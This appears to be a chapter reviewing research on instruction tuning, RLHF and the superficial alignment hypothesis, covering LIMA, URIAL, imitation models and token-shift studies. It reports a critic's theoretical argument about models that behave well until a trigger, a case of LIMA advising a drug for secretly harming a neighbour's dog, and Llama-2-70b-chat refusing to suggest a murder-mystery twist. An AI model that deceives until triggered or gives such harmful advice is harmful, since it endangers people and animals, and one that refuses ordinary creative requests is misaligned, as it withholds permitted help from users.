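
### Tk-Instruct's result on its own benchmark

Tk-Instruct's results appear to favor supervised training over RLHF. On the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, it scored 62.0 ROUGE-L, while InstructGPT scored 52.1 with 16 times as many parameters. Tk-Instruct led in every category of task, and a multilingual version beat InstructGPT by 13.3 points on 35 non-English tasks.

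Ouyang and colleagues' win rates favor RLHF, while these scores favor instruction tuning. The two results are compatible because each team tested the models on the kind of request it had trained its own models to handle, so neither result shows that one method is better overall.

Tk-Instruct was trained on short-answer tasks whose prompts followed the same layout as the test prompts, with a definition and two solved examples. InstructGPT was trained on instructions in many styles and on human preferences between whole answers.

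The scoring could add to this advantage. Suppose an inference question is about a shop that has sold out of umbrellas, and the reference answer is "no". A model that answers "no" scores 100. A customer might well prefer "No, the shop had none left by then", but that answer scores 2/9, or 22, because only one of its eight words is in the reference.

Tk-Instruct probably was better at these tasks, however, and the metric alone does not explain its 9.9-point lead. The solved examples in the prompt showed InstructGPT how long its answers should be, and human judgements had tracked ROUGE-L closely. Wang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on only 20 examples of each task to save money, but with 2,380 answers in total, a ten-point gap is unlikely to be luck. They also point out that InstructGPT's private training data might have overlapped with the test tasks, which would have helped it.

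OpenAI's own measurements also show that success with customers does not carry over to traditional benchmarks. The table gives the zero-shot scores Ouyang and colleagues report for their 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, including some that the passages don't answer, and DROP contains questions that require counting or arithmetic. Both are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. HellaSwag, the text-completion test on which T0 had trailed GPT-3, is scored by the percentage of correct choices.

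| Model | SQuADv2 | DROP | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 64.3 | 27.5 | 78.1 |
| Supervised baseline | 57.7 | 15.8 | 75.3 |
| PPO without pretraining text | 43.7 | 13.1 | 74.3 |
| InstructGPT | 59.9 | 15.2 | 80.7 |

The contractors liked GPT-3 least of these four models, but it scored highest in two of the three columns. Most of the loss on DROP came with supervised fine-tuning, before any PPO, while PPO without pretraining text caused most of the loss on SQuADv2. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the best general model would learn from both kinds of data.

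Neither team tested Tk-Instruct on customers' prompts, which would have completed the comparison. The poor results of the FLAN and T0 versions suggest that Tk-Instruct would have lost.

### Which of OpenAI's models used RLHF

There is a further problem with Tk-Instruct's victory over RLHF. The model that it beat had probably not gone through PPO.

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for several models. It offered the first to customers in early 2021, having trained it on demonstrations alone. Ouyang and colleagues state that the customers' prompts in their data came from people using early supervised models like it in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its API. Customers sent these models tens of thousands of prompts, which is modest evidence that demonstrations can produce a usable assistant.

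In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, in a post that also presented its research on PPO. OpenAI said in a note to the post that the deployed models were trained with the same human feedback but a "similar but slightly different" method. The note was easy to miss, and many readers assumed that the models they were paying for were RLHF models.

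OpenAI cleared up the matter late in 2022 with a page called "Model index for researchers", which listed its models by training method:

| Model on the API | Training method in OpenAI's index |
| --- | --- |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO with a reward model |

FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model-written answers that human labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

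FeedME uses human judgements without reinforcement learning. Unlike PPO, it leaves mediocre answers out of the training data instead of making them less likely, and its training set stays fixed as the model changes. Ouyang and colleagues had mentioned a similar idea for future work, imitating a selected part of the comparison data, but their paper does not compare it with PPO.

FeedME also did not train models purely on human demonstrations. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated answers came from a mixture of previously trained models, with very few if any from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If it had used PPO on some of them, the supervised model was learning to copy answers written by RLHF models.

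Wang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a model that uses reinforcement learning to incorporate human preferences. But they note in an appendix that the model they queried, on 30 May 2022, was text-davinci-001, which OpenAI's index lists as a FeedME model. Their experiment therefore compared two supervised models, one trained on NLP datasets and the other on demonstrations and highly rated answers. It is further evidence that a model does best on the kind of data it was trained on, but it has almost no bearing on whether PPO adds anything.

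Other research from 2022 also mistook text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 for RLHF models. Some of it attributed the models' behavior, such as giving nearly the same answer every time, to RLHF. Those observations may be accurate, but OpenAI trained both models by supervised fine-tuning.

PPO reached the API's main model only with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in late November 2022, days before ChatGPT. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article by Scale, the data-labelling company that had supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, draws the same distinction between the new model and its supervised predecessor. The InstructGPT paper had not compared PPO with supervised training on highly rated answers, and these two models differ in that way, but they may also differ in their data. OpenAI warned in its index that it generally used the best datasets available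 at the time, so even models with the same training method might have been trained on different data. An improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 could therefore come from PPO, from newer data or from both.

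## LIMA: 1,000 demonstrations judged by human raters

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta AI and three universities reported in *LIMA* that a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 demonstrations could compete with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. They were testing what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They infer from the hypothesis that "one could sufficiently tune a pretrained language model with a rather small set of ...".

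A subdistribution here is one part of the range of text a model can produce. On this view, when GPT-3 responded to the moon landing request with more requests, it had only picked the wrong format, and a few good examples should be enough to correct that.

### The thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that varied widely and answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took most of their examples from websites and wrote 200 themselves.

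| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average answer (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a family of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. The researchers sampled high-scoring questions from 174 of these sites and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They used the titles of wikiHow's how-to articles as prompts and the articles as answers. They chose the Reddit stories and poems by hand, because the most popular replies on Reddit are often jokes.

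The researchers kept a consistent tone in the answers they wrote themselves and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Preliminary experiments suggested that this consistency helped. Thirteen of their prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and in answering those they refused all or part of the request and explained why.

LIMA was trained without a reward model or comparisons, but human preferences still shaped its data. Stack Exchange users selected 400 of the 1,000 answers through their votes, much as OpenAI's labellers had selected highly rated answers for FeedME. LIMA also learned from more text than one would expect from 1,000 examples, because its answers average nearly 700 tokens, far more than most of InstructGPT's demonstrations had.

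Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, the largest of the models Meta had released that February, with the ordinary supervised loss. As training continued, the model got worse at predicting held-out answers while its own answers improved, as had happened with InstructGPT's baseline. The researchers therefore read its answers to 50 development prompts and chose a copy saved between the 5th and 10th passes over the data. At 32 examples per update, that copy had received only about 160 to 310 updates.

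### The results with and without ties

The test had 300 prompts. A second group of the researchers wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 came from Reddit. LIMA and five other models each wrote one answer to every prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and said which was significantly better, or that neither was. The researchers then repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the rater.

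Four of the comparison models were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 (DaVinci003 in the paper), Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The fifth was Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 52,000 answers written by an OpenAI model.

Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA's answer was equivalent or preferred in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003. These figures count every tie in LIMA's favour. *MetaAI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong with the subtitle "less is less for alignment", gives the shares that make them up:

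| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Neither | Opponent preferred | LIMA equal or preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |

Raters preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of comparisons, about three times as often as they preferred LIMA. They also preferred Bard more often than LIMA. LIMA was equal or preferred in 58% of its comparisons with Bard, but ties count for both models, and Bard was equal or preferred in 67%. Even DaVinci003 was equal or preferred in 56% of its comparisons with LIMA. A tie means only that the rater found neither answer significantly better, not that the two were equally good.

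LIMA beat DaVinci003 by a thin margin. If each prompt received one judgement, LIMA won about 132 comparisons and lost 105. Two evenly matched models would produce a gap at least that large slightly less than 10% of the time. LIMA's lead over Alpaca is far too large to be due to chance.

The ratings seem fairly consistent. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time. These figures give half credit when only one of the two raters declared a tie. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answers to its own in 19% of cases, close to the rate among human raters.

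The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers and rated 25 excellent and 6 failures. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine about a power company, they rated 9 answers excellent and 4 failures. The samples are small and the graders had built the model, but the results are reasonable evidence that 1,000 demonstrations can produce a usable assistant.

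### Varying the data

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the resulting models' answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. They used at least 2,000 examples because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable.

Training on Stack Exchange's varied questions produced significantly better grades than training on wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. The variety of the prompts may explain this, but wikiHow's answers are also more than three times as long, and the researchers acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Filtering Stack Exchange for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as much of the filtered data brought no improvement.

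The result on quantity is the strongest support for the title, *Less Is More for Alignment*, but it depends on how ChatGPT graded the answers. Zhou and colleagues' published grading instructions reserve the top grade for answers organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The criteria for the six grades do not explicitly include whether an answer is true. A model can probably learn good layout from a few examples, so grades could level off even if more data were still making the answers more accurate. All the added examples also came from one source, and Tk-Instruct had likewise gained little from more examples of the same tasks.

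A smaller experiment on conversation gives better support for the hypothesis. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and in 6 of 10 live conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. When a user asked it to turn its answer about visiting the 1969 moon landing into a fictional essay, it mostly repeated the answer. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training data and fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

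Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so better pretraining can't explain the difference. A model also probably couldn't learn to hold a conversation from 30 examples unless pretraining had already taught it most of the necessary skills. The researchers saw the same effect with structured documents. After they added six examples with formatting requirements, including a product page with set headings, LIMA could write a marketing plan with the sections a user asked for, although no training example was a marketing plan. The new examples changed how the model used earlier messages and laid out documents, but neither experiment tested whether its facts or reasoning improved.

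### From a good result to the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues write that LIMA's ability to compete with the best models after so little fine-tuning "strongly supports" the superficial alignment hypothesis. They also take it as a sign of how much pretraining matters relative to large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The human study doesn't justify conclusions that strong, because it didn't test a version of LLaMA 65B trained with RLHF.

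Only the comparison with Alpaca holds the pretrained model fixed. It shows that training on 1,000 selected answers can work better than training on 52,000 generated ones, but both models used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't test RLHF. The commercial models differed from LIMA in pretraining, post-training and, where publicly known, size. OpenAI trained DaVinci003 with PPO, but started from its own pretrained model. If LLaMA 65B was the better pretrained model, LIMA could have beaten DaVinci003 despite weaker post-training.

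The same problem makes GPT-4's win poor evidence against the hypothesis. A supporter can attribute the win to GPT-4's pretraining and a critic can attribute it to RLHF, and the study doesn't show which is right. To find out, the team would have had to train LIMA further with RLHF and ask raters to compare the two versions, which is closer to what Meta did with Llama 2 later that year.

The prompts probably favoured LIMA as well. Separate groups of researchers wrote the training and test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues disclose in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand and that the data shows some shared assumptions. Of the 50 test prompts they analysed, 43 had a training example with a related format. InstructGPT had a similar advantage when OpenAI tested it on prompts from its own customers. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the commercial models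 may have learned from millions of real users' prompts, so it is hard to say which side benefited more from familiar prompts.

Even a clean result would support the corollary more than the hypothesis. Suppose RLHF teaches a model something that demonstrations don't, such as when to admit that it doesn't know. A model without that ability could still write a good recipe or letter of advice, and raters who saw one answer to each prompt would be unlikely to notice what was missing. The hypothesis predicts that a small dataset will work well, but so does the less extreme view that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities and post-training adds some important ones.

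### Benchmarks and reliability

The LessWrong critic was surprised that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. The critic argued that users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write working code, and that a preference vote on 300 prompts is a poor substitute for testing those abilities.

Some commenters thought this went too far. One replied that MMLU and similar tests measure capability, which the alignment training of the time did not improve. Another thought human judgement was better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many are badly designed. They added that GPT-4 was the best publicly available model, so competing with it at all was an achievement.

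Those are good reasons not to rank assistants by MMLU, but weaker reasons to leave benchmarks out of a test of this hypothesis, which predicts how models will score on them. If alignment teaches almost nothing but format, LIMA should score about the same as the untuned LLaMA 65B on any test of knowledge, provided both models answer in the expected form. Zhou and colleagues did not check this. *LIMIT* (2023) later noted that there was still "scant evidence" that small, high-quality datasets of this kind led to good results on traditional benchmarks.

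The critic also argued that RLHF was meant to make harmful and false answers rare, which a preference study hardly measures. A chatbot that writes slightly better answers but abuses one user in ten could win most comparisons and still be much worse to use. Zhou and colleagues had tested safety separately on 30 sensitive prompts from the test set. LIMA responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user described a plan to secretly put something in a neighbour's dog's food, it suggested a drug and explained how to use it.

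For 13 training examples, 80% is a respectable result, though four unsafe answers to ten malicious prompts would be a serious failing in a public product. The researchers did not report the other models' safety on the same prompts, so the results don't show how much better or worse RLHF did. The critic also pointed out that the researchers had written most of the prompts themselves, and people are bad at finding weaknesses in their own systems.

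The critic's last argument was that fine-tuning on a small set of good answers could not rule out deceptive behaviour, while RLHF in principle could. The critic reasoned that some of the text a pretrained model learned from was written by harmful or deceptive people, and that the good answers are consistent with a deceptive writer who behaves well until some trigger. This was a theoretical argument, offered as a personal view with no experiment cited. A commenter objected that ruling out bad answers was never part of the hypothesis. The critic replied that the argument was against the corollary, and conceded that Zhou and colleagues do not define "sufficiently", so a model that is safe 80% of the time might meet their standard.

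That concession matters because researchers can't refute the corollary until someone sets a standard for it. LIMA's results confirm it by a low standard but count against it by the standard of a commercial product. Zhou and colleagues largely accept this, writing that LIMA is less robust than product-grade models and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response. They add that writing the training examples takes considerable mental effort and is difficult to scale up.

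### Models that learned from ChatGPT

Other supervised models had done surprisingly well that spring, but their training data came from OpenAI's models. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 instructions with answers and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, for less than $600 in all. Five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

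*Vicuna* (2023), from a group of university researchers called LMSYS, describes a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 80 questions and gave them a total score 92% as high as ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The percentage means less than it seems to, since the untuned LLaMA's total was 74% of Vicuna's on the same test.

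Alpaca and Vicuna were distilled from models trained with RLHF, so the answers they imitated already contained some of whatever RLHF had added. Their success shows that supervised training can copy much of an RLHF model's manner for little money, but not that RLHF was unnecessary, because those answers would not have existed without it. LIMA's answers came from people, which makes it the better evidence on this question despite its other problems.

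Raters can also miss a lot when they judge distilled models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. LIMA's percentages also include ties.

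The models did not improve, however, on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, which tests facts that can be found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after training on general ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on MMLU and a programming test did not improve either. Part of the fall on Natural Questions may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match and so penalises chatty answers. But that can't explain the lack of improvement across all the benchmarks.

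The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when it answered a second time, 83%. In one example, the imitation model explains the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but its explanation is wrong throughout. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expertise or much time reward answers that sound confident. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, so its agreement with the human raters in the LIMA study is only weak evidence of accuracy.

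This weakens LIMA's main evidence, which also came from crowd workers comparing answers. Yet Gudibande and colleagues largely agree with LIMA's hypothesis. More imitation data barely improved their models, while starting from a larger pretrained model improved them a lot, so they conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities. However, training on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised the larger LLaMA's score from 20 to 27. Those examples may have taught the model some facts, or only taught it to give the brief answers the test accepts.

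### Small chat datasets since LIMA

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents LIMA to students as a case where a few excellent examples help more than many poor ones. Researchers have been less sure what made LIMA's examples excellent. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. Models trained on these consistently beat models trained on LIMA's curated set, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as judges. Length may therefore explain part of LIMA's win over Alpaca, whose answers tend to be short. It may also have influenced the judges' scores in both experiments, since a longer answer can look more helpful than it is.

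Even that ranking may depend on how researchers train the models. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) fine-tunes the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately on LIMA's data and on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples, under a range of arbitrarily chosen training settings. Only some of the settings gave a conclusive result on all three test sets. Someone who tried a single setting could easily mistake its effect for a difference in data quality.

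Work on large general datasets supports LIMA's emphasis on quality but not its small dataset size. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) labelled the examples in two large post-training datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk, by quality and task, and built a mixture from the better ones. The new mixture outperformed both originals on a range of benchmarks, but it was only 14% smaller than Tulu and 27% smaller than SmolTalk.

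## What fine-tuning changes in a model's output, token by token

The raters in the LIMA study saw only finished answers, so they could not tell how much fine-tuning had changed the model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) looks for this change directly by comparing tuned models' word choices with their base models' predictions.

### Ranking the tuned model's choices

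In this method, the tuned model first answers a prompt, taking its most probable token at every step. For each position in that answer, the base model then receives the same prompt and the answer up to that point, and ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The position is called unshifted if the tuned model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

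Suppose the tuned model answers the moon landing request with "Sure! People went to the moon in a rocket." and that each word and punctuation mark is one token. The base model's ranks might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Sure | ! | People | went | to | the | moon | in | a | rocket | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | 60 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

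One of the 11 positions is shifted (9%), two are marginal (18%) and eight are unshifted (73%).

Lin and colleagues found similar proportions when they compared Llama-2-7b with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Shifted positions were about as rare in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were tuned on demonstrations alone.

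Most of the shifted tokens set the tone or structure of an answer. They include "Hello", "Thank", "However", the "1" that opens a numbered list, and the "sorry" and "cannot" of a refusal. Words that carry facts rarely shifted. In an answer about a dog breed, the tokens for the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all unshifted. Shifts were more common near the start of an answer.

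Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is good evidence that the facts in these answers came from pretraining. But the comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's preceding words. In the moon example, the base model on its own would probably have written another exercise and never reached the word "rocket". It matches eight tokens out of 11 only because it has already been given "Sure! People". The share of unshifted positions therefore measures how well a base model can continue a good answer, not how much of that answer it would have written on its own.

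### A prompt in place of fine-tuning

If a base model can continue a good answer, a suitable prompt might be enough to make it start one. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three requests with example answers. The answers are a list of types of renewable energy, advice to a detective on questioning a suspect, and a polite refusal to help torture a friend who stole money. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every user.

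GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety. The last column shows the average of all six grades.

| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b, simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
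| Vicuna-7b (supervised) | 4.43 | 4.33 | 4.60 | 4.46 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (RLHF) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct (supervised) | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (RLHF) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

Prompting the two stronger base models worked better than the developers' own fine-tuning, perhaps partly because the tuned versions were not very good. For instance, Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

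URIAL also benefited indirectly from RLHF. Lin and colleagues wrote their examples in the structured, friendly style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 because they had noticed that people liked it. They adapted their description of the assistant from the one for Llama-2-chat. URIAL shows that a base model can adopt this style from three examples, but OpenAI had already used RLHF to help find out which style people like.

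Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who had earlier tested LIMA's data against longer answers, checked URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, a standard test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10. OpenAI gave them access to the base version of GPT-4.

| Base model | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
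| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL came close to the tuned versions only for the first two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. For those two, it scored higher than the tuned versions on the first question. For the other models it scored well below them, mostly because of weaker answers to follow-up questions. With URIAL, GPT-4's base version scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, just as LIMA's original training data contained no dialogues. Adding a second exchange to each URIAL example raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

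URIAL's results are partly due to how Lin and colleagues generated text. They always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without examples, and URIAL raised this only to 7.00.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, they worked equally well on first-turn questions up to about 50 examples. After that, prompting stopped improving, while fine-tuning kept improving as the dataset grew to 4,000 examples and nearly matched the developer's version. If demonstrations only told the model which style to use, it is hard to see why thousands would help more than 50.

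### Instruction following from answers alone

When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's prompt and left only the answers, Mistral's score on first questions fell only slightly, from 6.99 to 6.94. Pairing each answer with the wrong question cut the score to 5.04.

Fine-tuning gives a similar result. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on LIMA's answers with the prompts left blank. They minimized −log P(y) instead of the usual −log P(y | x), so the training data never linked an answer y to a request x. The resulting Llama 2 still won 43.3% of length-corrected comparisons, scored by an automatic judge, against a Llama 2 trained on the full LIMA data. The base model won only 2.4% against the same opponent. Results for OLMo were almost the same, which matters because its developers had not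 deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining.

The models must therefore have learned in pretraining which answers go with which requests. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by asking how often

P(y | x) > P(y′ | x)

where y is the right answer to x and y′ is a good answer to some other request. The inequality held 80.4% of the time for the base Llama 2 and 77.4% after instruction tuning, so tuning had not improved this ability at all.

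A base model can fail to answer a request even when it gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, because it may give some other kind of text a higher probability than both. Suppose that after the moon landing request, another exercise is 20 times as likely as a good explanation, and a recipe for tiramisu is a tenth as likely as the explanation. If training makes every answer 100 times as likely, whatever the request, the explanation becomes five times as likely as the exercise, while the recipe remains a tenth as likely as the explanation. The model now answers correctly, though training has taught it nothing about the moon or about which answer fits the request.

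Fine-tuning on a single narrow task can also make a model follow other kinds of instructions. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on single tasks and compared each resulting model with a version trained on LIMA. The model trained on grade-school mathematics won 23.7% of comparisons, the one trained on poems won 22.9%, and the one trained on short Python programs won 16.9%. When asked how American states got their names, the poetry model explained it in ordinary prose. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which answered almost everything with more chess moves and won 2.1%, no better than the base model.

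Hewitt and colleagues also cautioned against reading much into the rarity of shifted tokens. A weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. To test whether the change is complicated for language models, they applied three handwritten rules to the base Llama 2 without any training. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, penalise repeated words, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons against the LIMA-trained version.

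That settles the objection for basic instruction following, which evidently takes very little to produce, but not for good answers. The model with three rules still lost about three-quarters of its comparisons to a small model trained on 1,000 examples, and Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the three answers they printed really good.

### Adapting only the output layer

Another way to find out how deep the change goes is to limit which part of the network can change. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers h, and its output layer multiplies h by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze every other layer of the base Llama 2 and trained a correction ΔW so that the new scores,

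(W + ΔW)h

gave nearly the same probabilities as Llama-2-chat. The correction can change which token the model picks, but not how it combines the words before it. Chen and colleagues call what such a correction can learn superficial knowledge.

The table shows their results for the 13-billion-parameter model as percentages. The last column is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

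| Model | Grade-school mathematics | TruthfulQA (true and informative) | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 base | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 11.4 | 51 | 82 |
| URIAL | 17.7 | 50 | 5 |
| New output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| Llama-2-chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |

The new output layer removed harmful answers, and toxic ones on a separate test, as completely as Meta's full training had. It recovered a little over 60% of the improvement in mathematics and about two-thirds of the improvement on TruthfulQA. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was similar in mathematics but almost absent on TruthfulQA, where the new layer scored 66 and full training scored 68.

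The comparison with URIAL and LIMA is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on questions from the same test sets, including 717 of the 817 in TruthfulQA. This training probably helped the output layer most on these tests, so the remaining gap in mathematics is more convincing.

One of their examples shows where the gap comes from. A customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The model with the new output layer sets out the steps much as Llama-2-chat does and gets all three amounts right, but adds them up to $894, while Llama-2-chat gives the correct total of $694. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding the numbers correctly depends on the deeper layers. One error is weak evidence for this, but the test scores also support it. The location of a change in the network is only one measure of how superficial the change is. *Operationalising the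 Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much information it takes to adapt a model.

### How much a few tokens can change

In the pastry problem, the base model's first choice for the decisive digit was 8, and Llama-2-chat's was 6. If 6 was the base model's second choice, Lin and colleagues would have classed the position as marginal and counted it among the 92.2% of positions where they found little or no shift, even though that digit determines whether the answer is right.

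A 7.8% share of shifted tokens is also larger than it sounds. Llama-2-7b-chat's answers in Lin and colleagues' test averaged 247 words, and many words take more than one token, so an answer of that length would contain at least 19 shifted tokens at that rate. Each one becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest of the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) illustrates this with a story in which the model happens to write "hotel" instead of "spaceship".

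*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) let a large base model write an answer but had a small tuned model supply a word whenever the large one gave no next token a high probability. In one example, 43 children try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many do not. Llama-2-70b alone answered 21. When the small model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", the large one worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17. On a test of such problems, Llama-2-70b scored 10.0% alone and the small model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, scored 25.5%. Together they scored 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of Llama-2-70b-chat, although the small model supplied only about a tenth of the words.

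This result supports both sides. Changing a small share of tokens more than quadrupled the large model's score, so a small shift in output can greatly change behaviour. But the small model could not solve most of the problems itself, so much of the ability must already have been in the large base model.

The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a checker rewards correct answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, reports almost no change at more than 83% of token positions in one trained model and more than 98% in another. Putting a small number of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions recovered the gains in accuracy, and putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions eliminated them.

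Fine-tuning can change a token's probability even at an unshifted position, because the label depends only on the token's rank. Suppose the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.95 at each of 100 positions, and the tuned model gives the same tokens 0.999. Every position is unshifted. But if the models pick tokens at random according to these probabilities, as chatbots often do, the tuned model has a 90% chance of choosing all 100 of these tokens and the base model has a 0.6% chance. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in practice. Mistral's tuned version scored about the same whichever sampling settings they used, while the base model's score depended heavily on the settings.

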